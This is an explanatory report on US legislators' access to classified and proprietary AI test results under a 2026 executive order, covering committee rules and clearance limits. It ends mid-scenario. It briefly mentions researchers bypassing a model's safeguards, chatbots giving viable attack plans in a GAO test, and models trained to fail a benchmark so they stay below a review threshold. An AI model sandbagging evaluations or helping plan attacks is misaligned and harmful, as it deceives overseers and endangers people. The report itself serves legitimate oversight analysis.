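# How legislators gain access to classified and proprietary AI safety information

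## What is kept from legislators, and who holds it

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and keep much of what they learn to themselves. Legislators can end up knowing little more than the public does, although they write the laws on AI, fund the government's testers and are supposed to oversee the officials who act on the results. Rules, agreements and customs determine which legislators and staff may read this material. Many of these predate the technology. The US House intelligence committee, for instance, still shares its secrets with other members under rules based on its 1977 founding resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

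In June 2026, President Trump told US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. His order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), does not require agencies to report the results to Congress.

### The material at issue

Six kinds of material recur in the disputes between legislators and the people who hold it.

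- Test results. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models (founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed twice since), used to publish reports on how safely particular systems performed. It has stopped, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why.
- Thresholds that trigger review. Under the June order, a model with enough hacking ability becomes a "covered frontier model". How much is enough is a secret.
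- Incident reports. In autumn 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House about past incidents in which its use of AI chatbots had raised concerns, as FedScoop reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.
- Company risk assessments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that its safeguards made the risks of its model Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. Except where a law obliges it to publish, the company decides how much of the testing behind such a conclusion anyone else sees.
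- Descriptions of security measures. Raskin and Garcia also asked what cybersecurity safeguards and data access controls surround the White House's chatbots. A full answer would be useful to a burglar too.
- Government orders to a company. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. It published neither the order nor its reasons, as lawyers noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

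### Classified, proprietary or merely unreleased

Classified information is government information that a law or executive order protects from disclosure because its release could damage national security. American presidents have written most of the classification rules. Congress has passed some statutes, but executive orders have more regularly determined who may classify information, at what levels, and who may read it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

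The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak. Confidential applies to "damage" to the national security, Secret to "serious damage", and Top Secret to "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the harm, and the information must fall under one of eight headings. The headings for technological matters relating to national security and for the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" fit AI testing well. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could come under the heading for weapons of mass destruction. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the collection reveals something that meets the standard, and a long table of test scores could be such a compilation.

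A security clearance does not open every document at its level. Under the order, a reader needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know": his or her duties must require the particular document. Need to know is, by the order's definition, "a determination within the executive branch". Taken literally, this lets an agency under scrutiny decide whether the people scrutinising it need its papers. (Congressional committees apply need-to-know tests of their own, but only to papers that have already reached them.)

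Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is classified intelligence material that requires a separate approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Aides in a House member's personal office cannot obtain that approval. If government testers built a hacking test from intelligence on how foreign spies break into networks, the results might well be SCI.

Proprietary information is material that a company keeps confidential for commercial reasons. It includes trade secrets, which are roughly information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A recipe is the standard example, and an AI company's nearest equivalents are its model's design and training data. The results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may also qualify because they show a rival or an attacker where the product is weak. The Congressional Research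 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions all three as subjects on which companies may face more probing questions if they join the government's voluntary review.

A company can claim that information is a trade secret without any official's approval, and unless somebody contests the claim, it is possible that nobody outside the company will ever examine it. Trade secrecy exists mainly to stop competitors from taking what they did not develop. Whether a company can also use it to withhold information from a legislature is a separate legal question.

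Some documents are neither classified nor proprietary, but legislators still do not get them. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show their models to the government before release. The White House finished the framework but did not release it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not, and quoted an official as saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft, but policymakers who expected to see details did not see them. Other documents carry markings such as "For Official Use Only", which look like classifications. The Congressional Research Service points out that these are only document designations, though the papers that bear them may still be unfit for public release.

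How a legislator can get access to a document depends on why it is withheld. For a classified paper, the legislator needs a reader with the right approvals and a secure place to read. For a proprietary one, the legislator needs the company's agreement or some power to compel disclosure. If a document is merely unreleased, the only obstacle may be an official's unwillingness to share it, which political pressure can sometimes overcome.

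Redaction, the removal or blacking out of parts of a document before release, is the usual compromise. The Obama administration's order requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are secret and at what level, so in principle they can strike out those portions and release the rest. In practice, the released version can reveal little. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records on the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets members of the public request government records, and the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was greyed out, although Gary Marcus is a critic of the policy and not a neutral reader. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according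 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A congressional committee has means other than a public records request, but a member who cannot use them sees only what the public sees.

### Agencies, companies and outside evaluators

Executive agencies hold the classified benchmark, the threshold and the orders they send to companies. The main agencies for AI testing in the United States are CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency whose director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. AI companies hold the models, their own tests and the records of how they built the models. Outside evaluators, which test models developed by others, hold their own results and methods, often under an agreement with the developer.

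Knowledge about any one model is usually scattered among all of these holders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale. The AI Security Institute is a UK government body, but to the US government it is an outside evaluator. If it passes findings to the US government in confidence, they become "foreign government information" under the US classification order, and officials presume that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security.

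A finding can also pass from one holder to another without reaching a legislator. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers thought they had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon alerted the government. The government then sent Anthropic an order by letter, which gave no specifics of the security concern. Anthropic said officials had offered it only verbal evidence. Four House members, two from each party, then wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what risk it had seen.

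Scattered knowledge helps a legislature in one way, because when one holder refuses a request, another may have similar, though seldom identical, information. A company's file may not include the government's threshold, and an agency's file may contain little about how the company built the model.

### A report that is both classified and proprietary

Suppose the NSA has written a report on a new model's hacking ability. Under the June order, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Government testers run the classified benchmark and write up the results.

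One page of that report (an invented example) might describe how the model broke into a simulated power company's network in nine out of twenty attempts, which puts it above the threshold for a covered frontier model. With the developer's safety filter on, it succeeded only twice, and the page would also explain how the filter works.

The sentence about the threshold is classified. The paragraph about the filter is the company's trade secret, and an agency might also classify it because it would help an attacker. Both the NSA and the developer have a reason to withhold the score of nine out of twenty, because it reveals something about a secret test and about a commercial product.

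The law allows this overlap. The Obama administration's order covers information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced "by or for" it, so an NSA report qualifies even though the model belongs to someone else. Commercial sensitivity is not a ground for classification under any of the eight headings, and officials may not classify information to restrain competition. The order also leaves protections under other laws intact, so the developer could still object to the page's release after the NSA declassified it. Waiving those objections would not declassify the page.

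A legislator needs approval from two gatekeepers to see the whole page. Learning only whether the model crossed the threshold requires nothing from the company, and a request for that fact is more likely to succeed than a request for the report.

### What legislators need it for

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress uses protected information to write laws, appropriate money and oversee the executive branch. Each of these uses has a current example in AI.

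Congress has to choose between keeping the review of frontier models voluntary and requiring tests before release. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Legislators need to know the criteria to judge whether they are too narrow.

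CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press's figures. Whether that is too little depends a good deal on what the centre's tests have caught and missed.

The signatories of the letter about Fable 5 sought to check officials' work by asking what analysis the Commerce Department had done before it acted and whether Anthropic's system differed from its rivals'. Without the answers, they could not judge whether the department had stopped a dangerous product or overreacted to a minor flaw.

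A summary can meet some of these needs while keeping dangerous details out of circulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained largely viable attack plans from all of them. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the public report omits the prompts and does not link the detailed findings to specific platforms. It still gave Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, enough information to call for legislation and promise a hearing.

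But GAO works for Congress, whereas a body under scrutiny that writes its own summary has a stake in what it leaves out. The American classification order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment, which suggests that some are tempted to do so. Critics have a similar concern about CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's reporting lines, and critics fear that somebody could alter or mute its findings, though this is not evidence that anyone has doctored a report.

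A summary can mislead a legislator even when it is given in good faith. The government took the bypass of Fable's safeguards seriously enough to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic reviewed what it believed to be the underlying report and concluded that other publicly available models could do the same things. An official and a company executive could each summarise that report sincerely and leave a legislator with opposite impressions. In the GAO case, the auditors agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials for statistical significance and that their tests did not support comparisons among the platforms. A legislator who heard only that all four chatbots had failed would not know about either limitation.

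A legislature needs more than one party's summary of the evidence to judge such disputes for itself. How can it get access to evidence held in classified systems and company files? Who may read that evidence, in what form and under what legal duty, and what may a member do with it afterwards?

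## How AI safety testing in the United States became classified

Before June 2026, the US government's main tester of AI models was CAISI, a civilian office that published some of its findings. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Legislators who read CAISI's reports therefore depended largely on the centre's practice of publishing them, which officials could end without changing a law.

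### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for testing frontier models. The officials were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, and the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main testing office, which had no guaranteed part in designing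 the tests except through the director of NIST, its parent institute.

Subsection (a) requires these officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model and score in the same way, so they can compare results. The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and the Treasury for the voluntary framework. The subsection applies only to hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

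The order is less clear than most accounts suggest about who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. It mentions the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, interprets it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model (*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both. That is probably how it works in practice, since the order names nobody else to designate models.

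Developers have no right to learn how their models performed. The agencies are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which could mean a full report, only a score or nothing. Hickok presumes participating companies will learn their own scores but adds that developers without security clearances may not. Legislators are not on the list of recipients, though officials could choose to brief them.

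Subsection (b) calls for the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the text, the window ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period, and it does not specify when the window starts or what happens if the testers have not finished when it ends.

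Subsection (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, because it does not limit the government's other legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Section 3 uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the benchmarking process. The order does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it.

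The order gives no role to Congress or the Government Accountability Office. The closest it comes to mentioning the legislature is in two standard clauses, one preserving the budget office's work on legislative proposals and the other making the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The second could be of some use to a committee. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for the benchmark unclear, so appropriators have a reason to ask who is paying for the tests. Two weeks after the signing, Hickok criticised the omission of Congress and the Government Accountability Office. She also wrote that the criteria and results would not be available through freedom of information requests. Protect Democracy's heavily redacted records show that she has been mostly right so far.

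### CAISI stops publishing

Within about a week of the signing, the government's public reports on AI models had stopped too. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The story relied on unnamed sources, but the White House spokeswoman it quoted did not deny the instruction.

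The halt was broader than the order. Section 3 classifies a process for measuring hacking ability, but the reported instruction covered CAISI's assessments in general, and CAISI also works on biological weapons and other threats. Congress and the public therefore lost reports on subjects the order does not cover.

Security may not have been the only motive for the halt. Some officials told the Journal they thought it showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and some were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever did it. The White House had already intervened at the centre before the order. In April it asked the new director, a former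 Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival, and in May it had CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and gave CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as his main example. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and Budd argued that its research on their security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

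Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He set no deadline and did not ask to see anything himself or through a committee. If officials had granted the request in full, the public would have regained access to CAISI's reports, but Congress would not have gained access to the classified benchmark.

The halt has outlasted the reason officials reportedly gave for it. They finished the framework in August, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre was still not publishing. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was filling in as its leader because the director hired after April's resignation had left after a few months. The centre's budget had not grown in three fiscal years,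 according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more money, and a House bill would double its budget to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said it needed closer to $100 million a year.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre now reports informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If they are right, the arrangement creates a practical problem for Congress. CAISSI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so a committee would naturally send its questions there, but the people who decide what the centre may publish might work elsewhere. The Associated Press also quoted a more hopeful view, that being closer to the president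 could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

### A finished framework that few have read

On Monday 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. It did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day White House staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller firms. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it.

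The White House gave no public reason for withholding its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts or something else. She quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating.

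Pressure to release the framework grew in September. Protect Democracy's lawsuit was in the news by the 3rd, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies followed with *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that secrecy would erode public trust and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, because the largest companies knew the rules and could help to shape them. In October, two Democratic senators raised a similar concern in a letter asking administration officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was still unreleased on 6 October, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

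In December it emerged that the government's reviews might be tougher than the order implies. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, an arrangement he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and the matter stayed secret for months. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

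VandeHei does not identify his sources for the rejections or name the models, so his account needs confirmation. He calls what the government did about encryption smart and proactive. But if his account is accurate, Congress has a formally voluntary system that works almost like preclearance. Subsection (c) does not settle whether that is lawful, because officials may have relied on other powers or the companies may have agreed.

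### What committees are known to have seen

As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that any committee of Congress has read the benchmark, the threshold, a model's scores or the framework.

Committees have questioned some of the officials involved, but mostly too early to learn much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order at an open Senate Finance Committee hearing on 3 June, the day after Trump signed it, when the agencies still had 59 days to produce the tests and the framework. He told Senator Mark Warner that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Kratsios appeared before the House science committee in July, also before the agencies had finished.

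Warner is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, so he would probably be among the first legislators to hear about an NSA testing programme. In August, however, he signed a letter complaining about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging models (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). The letter is decent evidence that he had not received a satisfactory answer, but weaker evidence that he had been told nothing, since a senator who has heard something in private may still ask about it in public to get a reply he can quote.

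The intelligence committees may also know more than they can reveal. In a November statement about exports of Nvidia chips, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, referred to the "regular intelligence briefings" that the committee receives (tracker in Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If one of those briefings had covered a model's test results, members would not normally be free to say so.

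Most of the legislators who wrote letters in 2026 were Democrats, whose party was in the minority and did not control the committees that issue subpoenas. Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. They will still face a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

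### Which parts need to be secret

The usual argument for classifying a hacking benchmark is that publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. This is a good reason to withhold the test tasks, but a weaker reason to withhold the results, the threshold and the procedure, as officials have also done.

If the NSA published the test tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or finding the flaw in a piece of software, a developer could train a model on the answers, or train it to fail so that it stayed below the threshold. A model could also learn the answers by accident if solutions spread across the websites used to train it. The score would then no longer measure what the model can do. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot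 detect. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, proposes standards for the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) and would also let officials keep their benchmarks classified.

The worry about training to the test justifies keeping the tasks private, but not classifying them. The difference matters to a legislature because officials could show a confidential but unclassified test to a committee aide who has no clearance. The case for classification depends on how much the tasks would help an attacker, which presumably varies from task to task.

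Somebody also has to check the secret tests. A badly designed task could make a dangerous model look harmless, and outside researchers cannot find errors in tests they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would add time and cost, and the review can last at most 30 days.

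Test results are harder to generalise about. A detailed report on how a model got into a network, or how a tester got around its safeguards, may be as useful to an attacker as the test tasks, but a summary usually is not. CAISI's published work on DeepSeek described significant security vulnerabilities, and the government evidently thought the benefits worth the risk. However, DeepSeek's models were foreign and open-source, so anyone could study them anyway, whereas a high score for an unreleased American model might help a foreign intelligence service choose which company to steal from. That is a reasonable ground for delaying publication, but it is much weaker once the model is on sale and the company has fixed the flaws.

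The encryption episode suggests that the government can disclose a finding without revealing the technique behind it. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. In December the NSA issued a public warning about encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The public learned that the weaknesses existed and that newer standards were unaffected. Congress could have learned at least this much months earlier, in closed session if necessary.

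The United States has long published comparable thresholds for other sensitive technologies. De Mooy points to export controls, which for decades have used public measures such as encryption key length or chip performance. Companies could tell which products the rules covered, even though the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

The main objection is that a developer who knows the line can stay just below it. De Mooy acknowledges the problem with thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. A bill before Congress would draw the line at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU draws one at 10²⁵. Developers can stay under such a figure and then make the model more capable with further training that needs little compute. She would therefore treat any public number as a first screen and test for dangerous abilities as well. Under the June order,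 though, a company that wants to avoid review can simply decline to take part, so a secret threshold prevents little evasion. (If VandeHei is right that reviews are less voluntary than they look, the objection is stronger.)

A threshold can also be public in one form and secret in another. "70 per cent on the NSA's test" would mean little to anyone who had not seen the test. A description in words, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", would show developers and legislators what the government is worried about while giving attackers very little help. (Both examples are invented.) Without such a description, Congress cannot tell whether the criteria are too narrow.

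Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure. The order itself revealed much of it, including the agencies involved and the length of the window. Officials have described the framework as unclassified and shown it to a roomful of companies. Perhaps they want freedom to change the process while it is new. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column defending the White House, argues that there is little to hide yet because nobody really knows how to certify a model as safe. It adds that the government's head start on new models could have strategic value in cyber operations, which officials would want to keep private. The second point is a reason to protect the testers' findings, but it does not explain why a developer should be unable to read whatever rules may exist for appealing a decision.

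De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models and that the government has not published its criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. With published criteria, a hospital or small bank that was left out would know how to qualify, and a legislator could ask why a particular company was let in.

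De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and give Congress unclassified summaries. If a review led to restrictions, the public would get prompt notice and a stated reason. None of this would reveal a test task or a model's weaknesses. For now, VandeHei's figure of "several" is the only public count of the models that the administration has rejected or pulled back.

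## Who in a legislature may read classified material

Before a member of Congress can make good use of a classified report, an agency has to share it, usually with a committee. The committee's chair may then have to approve the member's access. If the report is technical, the member also needs help from someone who understands it and has permission to read it. An AI test report can be held up at any of these stages.

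### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

Congress's strongest legal claim to the government's secrets comes from the National Security Act of 1947. The act, as now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The committees do not have to approve an activity before it starts.

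The congressional intelligence committees can also request particular documents. For intelligence work other than covert action, the U.S. Code requires agency heads to hand over any material either committee requests for its official duties, including the legal basis for the work. If the NSA's model tests count as intelligence work, either committee could request a specific test report.

The duty applies only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". But officials cannot cite the Act as authority to withhold information from these committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. A reasonable way to reconcile the two provisions is that an agency may be careful about how it shares a secret with the committees but may not treat them as unauthorised recipients.

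Agencies have more freedom in deciding what to report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), each intelligence agency determines which of its activities are reportable. It then generally has 14 days from that decision to notify the committees.

Testing a commercial AI model may not count as an intelligence activity. The Act says that the term includes covert action and financial intelligence, but does not otherwise define it there. The committees would have a good case that it does count, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and the president ordered the tests. The Congressional Research Service's examples of reportable matters include significant activities that the president specifically directs. The NSA could reply that measuring a company's product to defend American networks is cybersecurity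 work.

The committees can also argue from spending rules. Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency can generally spend appropriated money on intelligence or related work only if Congress specifically authorised that spending or the agency notified the relevant committees that it was moving money from something else. A committee could therefore ask the NSA which authorisation pays for the tests, and the answer would show whether the agency regards them as intelligence work.

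Extra secrecy can strengthen the committees' position. Before the NSA could put the tests into a "controlled access program", a formally restricted type of intelligence programme, it would have to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers. They would then be entitled to briefings at least twice a year.

None of this gives the House Science Committee a right to the report. The intelligence committees must alert their chamber, or other appropriate committees, to intelligence matters that need attention, but they decide which matters those are. A 1991 law requires them to share certain records with any member who asks, but only records about military personnel who are missing or held prisoner.

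The Science Committee can question NIST and its testing centre, CAISI, while the intelligence and defence committees oversee the NSA. Moving testing from CAISI to the NSA therefore changed which legislators are likely to see the results, as well as whether the public sees them.

### Notice to eight leaders

The law allows the president to tell fewer people about covert action, which means an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each action in a written "finding" and normally has to report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may report it only to the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

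The president must give the eight leaders written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days he must either give all members of the intelligence committees access to the finding or explain in writing why access must remain limited. In the meantime the other members get a general description. Congress added several of these safeguards in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the House accepted Senate proposals that tightened the reporting requirements but left the eight-leader structure unchanged.

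Testing a model in the United States is not covert action, so officials cannot use this provision to restrict a test report to eight people. Secretly using the same model to sabotage a foreign network might be covert action.

Officials sometimes brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, known as the Four Corners, on sensitive intelligence work other than covert action. No statute requires this custom, and neither committee's rules mention it, but members have reportedly accepted it as a way to reduce the risk of leaks. It has none of the safeguards Congress wrote for covert action, such as the 180-day review. Observers described early briefings of this kind as oral and often cursory.

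### The president's counter-claim

Presidents have long argued that the Constitution gives them control over classified information, whatever a statute says. Randolph Moss, a Justice Department lawyer, made this argument in *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures*, his 1998 testimony to the House intelligence committee about bills to let employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. He said the Senate's bill was unconstitutional because it would stop the president from deciding how, when and under what circumstances members received certain secrets.

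Moss's best argument was that someone who acts on the president's authority and answers to him should weigh the value of telling a legislator against the damage a leak might do. An employee who acts alone may know about one operation but not about the others that a disclosure would endanger.

Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers, disagreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998) contains testimony from both men. Fisher later studied George Washington's presidency, from which officials often draw their precedents, and concluded that it does not support exclusive presidential control. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised his study as evidence that Congress has an independent claim to the information. The best reason for that claim is that Congress has its own powers over defence and spending,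 and it cannot use them properly if the president chooses all the evidence.

Moss's argument is stronger against an employee acting alone than against a committee. A committee's request goes to the head of an agency, who answers to the president and can weigh the risks before handing anything over. But Moss stated his principle broadly enough that a president could also cite it when refusing a committee.

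In 1998, Congress passed a compromise law that gives whistleblowers from the intelligence agencies access to Congress only through the intelligence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers*. An NSA tester who thought the agency had cleared a dangerous model could not use that law to take classified evidence to the Science Committee.

### Members and their aides

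Members of Congress qualify for access to classified material by holding office, so they do not need security clearances. An agency or a committee must still accept that they need to know the information.

Since 1995 the House has also required each representative to swear, before seeing classified information, not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. The House Homeland Security Committee requires a further oath from members and staff. Senators take no secrecy oath, though all Senate aides with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements.

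The rules for aides are much stricter, as the Congressional Research Service's guide, updated in May 2026, shows.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a member's own office | Two at most | Two at most, plus one for members of certain committees |
| Committees that bring an extra aide | None | Armed Services; Foreign Relations; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; the Appropriations subcommittees on defence and on foreign operations |
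| Other cleared people in that office | None listed | One fellow or official on loan from an executive agency, and one systems administrator |
| SCI access for personal aides | Banned | No ban listed |
| Waivers of the limits | None listed | The majority or minority leader can grant one |

House aides cannot get interim clearances while they wait for a decision, and the House does not process requests during a retiring member's last year. A proposed House resolution would stop counting some military personnel towards the limit, but only if they work for certain committees, which do not include the Science Committee.

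Committees can have more cleared aides, and the House ban on access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) does not cover people who work only for a committee. The chair decides which committee jobs require a clearance and must make each clearance request. A minority member who wants the committee to clear an AI expert therefore needs a chair from the other party to cooperate. Democrats will gain the chairs' power over clearances in January 2027.

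Committee aides sometimes receive classified information before most members do. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed aides to the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was withholding one of those models, Mythos Preview, from the public because of the damage it could do by exploiting security flaws.

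### When another committee holds the report

A member who is not on the committee that holds a document must follow that committee's rules, which vary widely between committees.

When a member from outside the House intelligence committee asks to see its classified material, the chair decides after consulting the senior minority member. The chair can refuse, offer a briefing, or show the member some or all of the material. The committee also decides whether the member may bring a cleared aide or take notes. If the member wants to attend a closed hearing, the committee can ask that its own members and staff be allowed to attend classified hearings of the member's committee in return. The executive branch can ask the intelligence committee to limit what outsiders see, so an agency may retain some influence over a report after handing it over.

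The House Armed Services Committee's rules are supposed to ensure access to its classified material for any House member who asks, has the appropriate clearance and has a need to know. When the Senate intelligence committee shares classified material, it reminds recipients of their duty to protect it, and its security director records who received what.

An ordinary House member may therefore get access to an NSA report more easily if the agency has given a copy to the Armed Services Committee than if only the intelligence committee has one.

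### One report, two readers

Suppose the NSA writes a report on a new AI model's hacking ability and classifies it as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). It offers the report to a representative on the House Science Committee and a senator on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and accepts that both have a need to know.

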